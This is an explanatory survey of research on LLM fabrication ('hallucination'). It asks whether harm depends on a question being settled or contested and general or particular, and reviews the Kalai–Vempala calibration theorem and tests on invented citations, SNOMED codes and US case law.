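# Does the Harm of AI Fabrication Depend on How Settled and How Specific the Question Is?

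## The two properties of a question and the competing claims about harm

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Sometimes the text includes an invented court case or blood-test result, stated in the same assured tone as the rest. A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a model invents and presents as fact. Many researchers say "hallucination" instead, and some say "confabulation".

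Some fabrications do much more harm than others. An invented drug allergy can keep a patient from the right treatment, while an invented middle name in a pub quiz does no harm. Some of the difference clearly comes from the setting, but some may come from whether the question's answer is settled or contested, and whether it concerns a general principle or a particular fact. Writers on law, medicine and AI ethics have made conflicting arguments that bear on this.

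### What counts as a fabrication

NIST, the US standards agency, defines confabulation in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The profile also counts output that strays from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. This definition covers nearly every confident error.

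In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked several times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D instead. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model has learned from bad data and repeats every time, and from failures of reasoning.

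A lawyer's question about how long her client has to appeal shows how fabrication differs from other kinds of answer. If the model cites a ruling that does not exist, that is a fabrication. If it has the right period but miscounts the days, it has made a reasoning error. If it gives the period that applied before last year's amendment, the answer is outdated. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early survey, calls this "locking in" knowledge at a single moment. If the model argues for a reading of the statute that most judges reject but some serious scholars defend, it has offered a minority opinion, which is a problem only if the model presents it as agreed law.

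Missing the deadline harms the client equally whichever of these happened, but the remedies differ. An up-to-date database fixes an outdated answer but not bad arithmetic.

### Settled or contested, general or particular

A question is settled when qualified people agree on it and an accepted authority or method fixes the answer. It is contested when qualified people disagree or nobody has answered it yet. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) lists several reasons why it can be hard to say whether a statement is true: it may be vague, ambiguous or subjective, or it may be objective in principle with no consensus about the answer. Only the last is a clear case of a contested question. A vague question, for example, needs rewording before it can be classed as settled or contested.

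A general principle is a rule, doctrine or mechanism that covers many cases. A particular fact is a detail about one case, person, document or event. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical safety model, makes roughly this distinction between two of its categories of hallucination, getting established medical knowledge wrong and contradicting a specific patient's information. The line is not perfectly sharp. For example, sotorasib's target is a fact about one drug, but it matters for every patient who takes it.

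Both properties belong to individual questions and can vary within a profession. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, dropped law from their Arabic test of 827 questions because legal rules differ so much between countries that a single ground truth (the reference answer against which an evaluation scores a model) was hard to define. That was sensible for their purpose. But many legal questions become settled once they name the country, and the year in which a court decided a given case is the same everywhere. A single judgment can also contain both a rule and facts about the parties.

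The two properties give four combinations. Here is one question of each kind from each field:

| | Law | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, general | What must a claimant prove in negligence? | Does insulin lower blood sugar? | Is energy conserved in an isolated system? |
| Settled, particular | In what year did the court decide *Brown v. Board of Education*? | What was this patient's potassium level this morning? | Which mutant protein does sotorasib target? |
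| Contested, general | Should judges read a constitution by its original meaning? | Does routine prostate screening do men in their fifties more good than harm? | What is dark matter made of? |
| Contested, particular | Was this driver careless, when the witnesses disagree? | Which of two plausible diseases explains this patient's symptoms? | Was the object that exploded over Tunguska in 1908 an asteroid or a comet? |

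### Can an answer to a contested question be a fabrication?

Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, doubts that one can always tell whether an answer is a hallucination. She argues that calling a statement a hallucination requires a ground truth to compare it with. Legal texts provide one for questions such as whether a case exists or when a court decided it. Open-ended legal questions often have none, and two eminent judges can rely on the same law and reach opposite conclusions. Unless the model's answer is nonsense or contradicts established doctrine (her example is the claim that contracts require *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law), nobody can say whether it is a hallucination or an unusual but possible application of the law. Mik would ask whether such answers are legally "feasible" and keep "hallucination" for output that can be right or wrong.

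This causes two practical problems. Readers with the least legal knowledge catch the fewest errors, because what they notice depends on their training. And software that detects hallucinations by comparing output with a reference answer has no reference answer to use. Much as Mik would predict, *HalluScore* excludes opinion questions and any question on which reliable sources conflict, in addition to law.

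A good reply to Mik, which leaves most of her argument intact, is that a false quotation is false however contested the point it is supposed to support. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, accepts her point that many legal queries have no single clear answer. It still classes an answer as hallucinated if the answer is incorrect or wrongly claims that a source supports it. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, one of the tools offered a real case in which somebody else wrote the opinion. That answer is wrong under any theory of legal interpretation. Mik herself grants that a hallucination is easy to establish when a model misrepresents a legal source.

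The check is also workable, at least when the source is available. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave language models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. For each claim, a model had to say whether the decision supported it, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models reached an accuracy of 0.97. They were worse at spotting missing support than contradiction, and plausible invented citations caused the largest drop in performance. This matters because invented citations are the typical legal fabrication. A language model wrote the test claims, so the score may not carry over to real briefs.

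Mik's argument and the reply apply to different parts of the same answer. A conclusion such as "The better view is that this clause is void" may be neither true nor false, but the quotations supporting it and the assertion that most courts agree are either true or false. A fabrication on a contested question will therefore often be a false claim about a specific fact, made in support of an arguable conclusion.

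Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, who also measured how often models get US federal cases wrong, sort legal hallucinations by what the output fails to match:

- the prompt, as when a model mischaracterizes an opinion that the user has pasted in;
- the training data, as when it argues creatively beyond anything it has read;
- the facts of the world, as when it misstates the law.

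Dahl and colleagues write that a lawyer might even welcome some output of the first two kinds, such as a new analogy. But a lawyer "cannot tolerate" misstatements of law, because courts in a common law system must follow earlier decisions. (A new analogy presented as new is not a fabrication in the sense used above, but it becomes one when the model attributes it to a judge.) They add that the ranking may change with the user. People who represent themselves in court probably need protection from false statements of law and from false premises in their own questions, while a sophisticated lawyer might prefer a tool that sticks to the prompt.

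### Expected harm

NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. It locates the danger of confabulation in users who believe the false content and then act on it or pass it on. So a fabrication has to get past somebody before it does damage, and it helps to split the probability in two:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{fabrication}) \times P(\text{undetected}) \times \text{cost if acted on}$$

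The three-part product follows from NIST's account, though it is not the agency's own formula. The first factor depends on the model and on what the user asks. The second is the chance that no person or software catches the fabrication before someone acts on it, which depends on the reader's knowledge, the time available and whether there is a record to consult. The third depends on what is at stake and on whether anyone can undo the damage.

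Suppose nurses on a ward ask a model for patients' potassium levels, and the model invents the figure 2 times in 100. If a quarter of the inventions go unnoticed, and each unnoticed one costs $20,000 on average, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.25 × $20,000, or $100 per question. If the laboratory record is shown beside each answer, so that only 1 invention in 20 goes unnoticed, the expected harm for the same model and patients falls to $20 per question.

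The properties of a question do not affect all three factors in the same way. Asking about particular facts seems to raise the first. While choosing hard questions, Alansari and Luqman saw more hallucinations where a question involved names, dates or statistics, or called for exact recall, though this was not a controlled comparison. But a particular fact is often recorded somewhere, which lowers the second factor for anyone who checks.

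Settledness works differently because it may make fabrications rarer but also lead people to stop checking for them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, hold that models do well on questions with a clear answer that appears often in the training data. On checking, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it. In a hypothetical case, users check nearly everything the less accurate model writes and miss 1 error in 100, so 5 of its 500 errors per 1,000 answers get through. If they check nothing the more accurate model writes, all 10 of its errors do. The same could happen between two questions put to one model, since a reader who distrusts its views on constitutional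 theory may still copy a date from it without checking.

### Three claims about where fabrication does most harm

One claim is that fabrication does the most harm when the question is about a settled, particular fact. A potassium level or a filing deadline leaves no room for judgment, so people base decisions directly on a wrong one. Expertise gives limited protection, because a doctor who knows the normal range for potassium still cannot tell that this patient's reading was 2.9 when the model gives 3.9. Because everybody knows that a right answer exists, the reader takes the number as a report and has no reason to weigh it like an opinion.

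None of the authors discussed here fully holds the claim that fabrication is more harmful when a question is both settled and specific. Dahl and colleagues support the settled half, since they find departures from controlling law intolerable, but their objection covers false doctrine as well as false details about one case. NIST's example of a confabulated patient summary that leads doctors to the wrong treatment fits the claim well, but it is only an example. *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that describe images, uses a five-point severity scale that rises with the confidence and specificity of the invented content, but this scoring rule does not show that specific inventions hurt people more.

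The rival claim is based on how easily fabrications are detected. An invented potassium level will eventually be checked against a laboratory record, but an invented consensus about a disputed treatment may go unchallenged. The people who could object already disagree among themselves, and each may assume the false statement comes from another school of thought. It can then spread into summaries and textbooks without anyone having a clear reason to correct it.

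Wachter and colleagues come closest to this. They rank "careless speech", confident text with subtle inaccuracies that only an expert would detect, as a greater risk than obvious hallucinations, and they expect it to be common where answers are ambiguous, complex or time-sensitive. The harm they describe is the gradual erosion of shared knowledge, which does not include one patient's injury. Their category also includes a wrong birthplace, which is an error about a settled and specific fact. Their ranking is therefore based on subtlety, and subtle errors also occur on settled questions. *Hallucination-Free?* warns that a real case cited for something it does not support may be more dangerous than an invented case. That error is fully checkable, but the reader has to open the case and understand it to see the problem.

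The third claim is that harm depends mainly on the stakes and on who checks the answer, and that the subject matter adds little. Which side of the road to drive on is a settled, general and mundane question, but a false answer can kill a tourist. A false claim about dark matter usually harms nobody. On this view, one should ask what the reader will do with the answer and who will check it first. Rules that classify AI systems by their use rest on roughly the same idea.

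Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, holds part of this view for medicine. He argues that the impact of hallucinated content often depends less on whether it is correct than on whether a patient can act on it. He scored answers to 200 artificial patient questions by counting risky phrases, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, and weighting them by severity. Treatment instructions appeared in 31% of the answers from one small model and in 2.5% of those from a smaller model in the same family. Because the score ignores whether the advice was right, the study assumes rather than tests that actionability matters more than correctness. As for checking, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire for users and starts from the premise that how users interpret a hallucination determines its practical consequences. According to the paper, researchers have largely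 left this unmeasured.

The third claim is hard to refute if "checking" means whatever makes detection likely. But how well a reader can check an answer depends partly on the question. A nurse with one minute and access to the chart can confirm a potassium level, but she can't determine whether a disputed treatment works, even if a mistake would harm the patient just as much. To show that subject matter adds little, researchers would have to change only the kind of question, keep the stakes, the reader and the time for checking fixed, and find that about as many fabrications go undetected.

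## Why models invent rare particular facts: a theorem and its tests

Readers can only miss fabrications that models produce, so it matters how often models fabricate. A theorem published in 2024 gives a reason to expect more fabrication on names, dates and statistics, as Alansari and Luqman noticed. The theorem covers rare facts that follow no rule, which are not quite the same as particular facts. Tests of it so far have given mixed results.

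### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish facts that a model has to see from facts that it can work out. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alex Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. This can't be derived from other facts, so a model cannot know it unless it is in the training data. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120523, follows from rules, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right even if nobody has written that inequality down.

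Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get systematic facts wrong, and they note that people often class such mistakes as reasoning errors. Models still make them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one. A better model can fix a mistake like this, but even the best model can't work out what a stranger ate for lunch from data that never mention it.

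### From butterflies to a lower bound

The theorem builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, using an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next butterfly will belong to a new species is 20 in 100, or 20%. To see why, imagine she sets aside one of the 100 at random and looks for its species among the other 99. She will fail to find it only if she picked one of the 20.

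The monofact rate applies the same idea to facts. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If the rate is 20%, about 20% of new documents from the same source would state a fact that isn't in the training data.

Calibration links this property of the text to the model. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to language models. They group all possible statements by how likely the model is to produce them, and call the model calibrated if, in every group, that likelihood matches on average how often the statements appear in real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are pushed towards calibration by pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. A badly calibrated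 model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

A calibrated model must therefore produce statements that it has never seen about as often as real text contains them. But it has no way to tell which of the unseen statements are true. If the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly every new statement that it produces will be false, and its hallucination rate will come out close to the monofact rate or above it. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the learning algorithm:

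$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and miscalibration runs from 0 (a calibrated model) to 1. The last two terms are usually tiny.

For example, suppose a million posts each report one lunch, and 200,000 of the lunches appear only once, so the monofact rate is 0.2. Suppose false lunches outnumber true ones by a million to one and the model's miscalibration is 0.03. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.16, so the model will invent at least 16% of the lunches it reports. If its miscalibration were 0.25, the bound would be negative and would no longer set a minimum rate of invention.

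Nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala show this by describing a useless but nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. It memorizes the training data, repeats facts from it most of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem describes a model that writes without a prompt and never declines to answer. The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstention. It replaces the monofact rate with a "singleton rate", which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. An "I don't know" reply does not count as an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

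The 2025 formula also works for questions with few possible answers. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The third term in the 2024 formula is therefore 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels any monofact rate below 82%. The matching term in the 2025 formula is 2/364, or about 0.005. With a singleton rate of 0.2, miscalibration of 0.03 and 100 million training examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 15%. With 1 million examples it drops to about 5%, because the correction for sample size is larger.

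The proof compares writing answers with judging them. The judging test is to tell valid answers from invalid ones in an equal mix of both. Any language model can take this test, because the answers it finds likely can be counted as its guesses at the valid ones. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on the test, again minus small terms. Nobody can do better than chance on the birthdays of people whom the training data never mention, so a calibrated model must also get such birthdays wrong when it writes.

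### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The 2024 proof depends on several simplifications:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- The training data contain no errors, and the world that they describe does not change.
- Falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Every statement that the model has not seen is equally likely to be true.

The result is more striking because it assumes perfect data, when errors in the data would normally add to a model's own. The assumption that each document contains only one fact is more questionable, since Kalai and Vempala concede that models might hallucinate less than the bound requires if documents contain several.

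The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is how it formalizes "arbitrary". This assumption fails for anyone with regular habits. If Alex Wilkins has the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can guess what he will have next Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which some unseen statements are likelier than others, but the bound weakens as the differences grow.

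The theorem covers pretrained, calibrated models, so the percentages above are not predictions about ChatGPT. Developers don't have to deploy such models, and they train chatbots further after pretraining, which tends to reduce both hallucination and calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". They think chatbots still hallucinate largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

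Poor calibration is not enough to prevent fabrication, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumptions that falsehoods are far more numerous and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but do not require the model to be calibrated. They prove that a model which ever goes beyond its training data will almost certainly produce some falsehoods. If it spreads its guesses widely, most will be false because falsehoods are so numerous, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the right ones. They add that feedback on which outputs are correct might help in practice.

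None of these results measures harm. They count an invented lunch and an invented drug allergy as one error each, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores how bad an error is. The results also don't cover contested questions, because they require every statement to be either true or false. The theorem does give a reason why the chance of a fabrication, the first factor in expected harm, should be higher for some settled questions than for others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) extends the reasoning behind these results to scientific discovery.

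### Facts that appear many times

The theorem does not explain invented references, the best-known fabrications. A published article usually appears in the author's CV, several indexes and other people's bibliographies, so it rarely appears only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason why models must invent references. They suspect that models do so because they lack the capacity to store so many.

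Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has been shown every true fact of some patternless kind, such as phone numbers, and only has to judge whether a given statement is one of them. Its memory is too small to store them all perfectly. Guo and Li prove that the most efficient use of that memory is to assign high confidence to every true fact and exactly the same confidence to a fraction of the false statements, rather than to forget some facts or become unsure about all of them.

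The fraction of false statements that the model accepts as true depends only on how much memory it uses per fact. With 5 bits per fact, the fraction is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. With 10 bits it is about 1 in 1,000, which still leaves billions of false statements when there are trillions of possible ones. Because the model assigns these the same confidence as the true facts, no confidence threshold can remove them without removing the true facts too.

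Guo and Li tested this by training a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model to recognize 10,000 13-digit numbers, which were random in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. Across twelve runs, the model's scores came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical optimum. The model was judging numbers rather than writing them, so this is not direct evidence about invented references. But it makes Kalai and Vempala's suspicion more plausible, and it suggests that a model can confuse a fact it has seen many times with a false one. It also suggests why retrieval helps, since a model that can look up a reference doesn't need to store it.

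### Is "arbitrary" the same as "particular"?

Facts can be arbitrary or systematic at any level of generality, as these questions show:

| | Arbitrary | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| General | How long does a person have to sue over a broken contract? | Is the sum of two odd numbers always even? |
| Particular | What is this stranger's birthday? | On which weekday did March 1, 1900 fall? |

Legal doctrine is general, but much of it is partly arbitrary. A time limit for suing may cover every contract in a country, but a lawyer has to look it up because the legislature could have chosen a different number. How the limit applies to her client is closer to a systematic question, since she can often reason it out once she knows the limit. By contrast, the weekday of a particular date in 1900 is a fact about a single day, but it can be worked out from the rules of the calendar.

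General principles are safer mostly because they are repeated more often. What a claimant must prove in negligence appears in many textbooks, lecture notes and judgments, whereas the sum one claimant won may appear in a single document. So the theorem suggests that particular facts are riskier because they tend to be rarer, though there are exceptions in both directions. Einstein's birthday is a particular fact, but Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get such facts wrong because so many documents repeat them. The contract law of a small country is general but may appear in few documents.

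This morning's potassium level is a different case again, because it does not appear in the training data at all. A model without access to the patient's chart can only guess or decline to answer. If the model has the chart, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to get the number wrong, since one can check the answer against the text and discard it if they disagree. (Models do still sometimes misreport documents that users give them.)

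### Varying rarity on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item using only the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 real film records, which listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

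The 50% figure can be consistent with a monofact rate of 100% because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, and the two rose together. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly. The exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so they treat the theorem as a guide to which quantities should rise and fall together.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data, and they also learned faster.

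The theorem also implies that a model might hallucinate less if it became overconfident about facts it has seen. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. In one model, Google's T5-Small, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, but the model stopped improving at filling in facts on request, while a model trained without the repetition slowly got better. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

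Because the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared, these experiments are good evidence that one-off facts cause fabrication rather than merely correlating with it. However, the models were tiny by current standards and the facts were short, tidy records, so the experiments don't show whether rarity matters as much in a commercial chatbot.

### Citations on three mental disorders

Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested a task closer to ordinary use. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, to write six literature reviews with at least 20 citations each. The reviews covered three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived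 flaws in one's appearance) least of all. For each disorder, they requested one general overview and one review of the evidence on digital treatments.

The team looked for every citation in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases. They counted it as fabricated if they could find no real publication with closely matching authors and title. GPT-4o had invented 35 of the 176 citations, or 20%:

| | General prompt | Specialized prompt | Both |
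|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

The model invented far fewer citations on depression, the most familiar of the three disorders, than on either of the others. The evidence for an effect of specialized prompts is much weaker. They led to more invented citations overall than general prompts did, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). It was significant only for binge eating disorder, and for body dysmorphic disorder the general prompt led to more invented citations. Both kinds of prompt asked for citations, which are all particular facts, and differed only in how narrow a topic the citations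 had to support. The results therefore don't compare general principles with particular facts.

The 176 citations also came from only six outputs, all from one model, because Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt once. Citations within a review may not be independent, because a model that invents one may go on to invent more. The statistical tests assume independence, so the differences are probably less certain than the test results suggest. Another run of the same prompts could give a different pattern, especially in the smaller cells of the table.

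Even if the effect of familiarity is real, the theorem does not straightforwardly predict it, because most published articles appear more than once whatever their topic. Limited memory fits the effect better, since a model without room for every paper might retain the widely cited ones and mix up the details of the rest. The errors in the 141 real citations also suggest limited memory. About 15% of the citations had a mistake in the list of authors, but 38% of the DOIs, the codes that link to an article online, were wrong. Authors' names tend to go with a topic, but much of a DOI is an arbitrary string that a model would have to memorize.

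Wrong DOIs can also make a fabrication harder to spot. Of the 33 invented citations that came with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article. Someone who checked only that the link worked would have missed those fabrications.

### Medical codes that are common and still invented

SNOMED CT is a catalogue that gives every medical concept a numeric code so that hospital computers can exchange records. The code for pneumonia is 233604007. Most of the digits are arbitrary, but a formula determines the last one from the others so that software can catch typing mistakes.

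In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to supply codes for the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition of the catalogue.

Rarity explained very little of how often the models invented codes. Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge summaries and compared this with how often the models invented a code for it. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the correlation was only −0.04, and frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. How often a given phrase occurred made no significant difference. The models invented codes most often for short abbreviations,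 mainly ones such as MCV, MCH and RDW, which are measurements from a routine blood count.

Specificity was a slightly better predictor. SNOMED CT arranges its concepts in a hierarchy from broad to narrow, and the models invented more codes for the narrower ones. The correlation was 0.09, so specificity still explained less than 1% of the variation.

This does not refute the theorem, which sets a minimum average rate for pretrained models and does not predict which items a chatbot will get wrong. The measure of rarity is also a problem, because the theorem depends on how often a code appears next to its concept in the training data. A doctor who writes "MCV" in a discharge summary doesn't add the code, so a concept can be common in hospitals while its code is rare in anything a model has read. Born and colleagues suggest that the codes of broader concepts appear more often in training data,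 but they had no way to count those appearances. The correlation they used also measures straight-line relationships, so it could miss most of the effect if invention rises sharply only among the rarest concepts.

Some of the codes counted as inventions were real. GPT-5.2 often answered with codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue that covers laboratory tests, and occasionally the code was the right one for the phrase. Using the wrong catalogue is a failure to follow instructions, and there is no obvious reason why it should depend on rarity.

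Still, the result counts against the simple account that models invent rare facts and can be trusted with common ones. A hospital can see which conditions are common on its wards, but not how often their codes appeared in a model's training data. Born and colleagues found that the frequency a hospital can see barely predicted the failures. Some failures also had little to do with rarity on any measure. In most of the experiments, over 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong final digit. A model that had learned the formula for that digit would at least have invented well-formed codes, so this is a mistake about a systematic fact, much like miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

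Retrieval almost eliminated the invented codes. When the models chose from a short list of real codes, GPT-5.2 invented none and each Claude model invented one. But Opus 4.6 then found only 25% of the codes in the reference annotations, down from 55% when it relied on memory. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system and whose software produced many of the reference annotations. This could have biased the measure of whether the models chose the right codes, but not the counts of invented codes, which don't depend on the annotations.

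Real but wrong codes may do more harm than invented ones, because a hospital computer that rejects nonexistent codes would stop every invented code but let the wrong ones through. In another experiment, the researchers marked the phrases so that the models only had to supply the codes. Of the real codes that Opus 4.6 supplied, 52% matched the reference. Some of the others were probably near misses, such as a slightly broader concept than the annotators had chosen.

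## Legal questions: general doctrine, regional differences and case details

If models do better on general principles because so many documents repeat them, they should be more accurate on general legal doctrine than on regional differences or case details. Tests of legal questions since 2023 partly support this prediction, since models are more accurate about famous cases than obscure ones. But the tests don't show that models are reliable on general doctrine.

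### Questions about federal cases

Dahl and colleagues ran the first large test. It is now mostly of historical interest because it used models from 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2). The team sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts, which were the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases start. They sent the models more than 800,000 queries of 14 kinds, from whether a case exists to what legal principle it established. On questions with a recorded answer, hallucination rates ranged from 58% of queries for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Declining to answer did not count as a hallucination.

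The team could compare answers to nine kinds of question with legal databases. The other five kinds ask for things that no database lists in a form a computer can check, such as a case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for. For these, the team asked a model each question twice, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If one answer says the landlord won and the other says the tenant won, the team can tell that at least one is false without looking up the case.

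This method misses any mistake that a model makes consistently, so Dahl and colleagues present the results as lower bounds. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself on the central holding of 60 out of 100 Supreme Court cases. At least 60 of its 200 answers, or 30%, were therefore false, since one answer in each contradictory pair could be right. The true rate for the models as a group was probably far higher. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, checked 300 of the model-written holdings from this dataset by hand and could confirm only 42 as sound.

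GPT-4 was the best of the four models overall. These are its hallucination rates on some of the questions:

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
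| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Does it agree with another given case? | 45% | not asked | not asked |
| What is its central holding? (share of contradictory pairs) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all the models and checkable questions, hallucinations were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. But the rows are hard to compare. A model can name the court for any Supreme Court case from the citation alone, while for a district court case it has to choose among 94 courts. Guessing will also be wrong half the time on a question with two possible answers, and nearly always on a question about a judge's name.

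The citation row runs the other way, probably because GPT-4 declined more often when the case was obscure. Willingness to answer can change the results enormously. When the team simply asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost never hallucinated, presumably because they declined. When the prompt included three sample questions with answers, GPT-4 hallucinated on 64% of the cases and GPT-3.5 on all of them. The samples can't have made the models more ignorant. They probably led them to supply a quotation whether or not they knew one. (On most other questions, the samples made little difference.)

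Three of the four models hallucinated much less on the most prominent 10% of Supreme Court cases, which Dahl and colleagues identified by how central each case is in the network of citations between cases. The models also did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. Among the appeals courts, they did well on those covering California and New York but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential. How often people write about a court may therefore matter, but its reputation is a poor guide to how accurately models answer questions about it.

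### Do two cases agree?

The question about agreement comes closest to testing doctrine. The editors of Shepard's Citations, a legal citation service, record whether later decisions followed an earlier one or departed from it. Dahl and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of cases from these records and asked the models whether the two cases agreed. The models were wrong on 45% to 50% of the pairs, hardly better than chance, even though the task covered only citations to the Supreme Court, on whose cases they were generally most accurate. The team concluded that the models had little knowledge of substantive legal doctrine.

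This is good evidence against trusting the 2023 models with case law. It is weaker evidence about general principles, because all 14 kinds of question name a case and none tests a rule on its own. Even the relationship between two named cases is a particular fact. A model could explain the law of negligence well without knowing whether a decision from 1911 followed one from 1887.

### Research tools that look up the law

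*Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, did include questions about rules. In the spring of 2024, the team tested three commercial research tools that use retrieval: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". To avoid picking questions that made the tools look bad, the team publicly registered all 202 of them before testing:

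- 80 were general research questions, including practice questions for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, such as questions about overruled cases or points on which appeals courts disagree.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from somebody's solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts about a case, such as who wrote the opinion.

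Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to a chart from the study that appears in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, but by much less than the marketing suggested.

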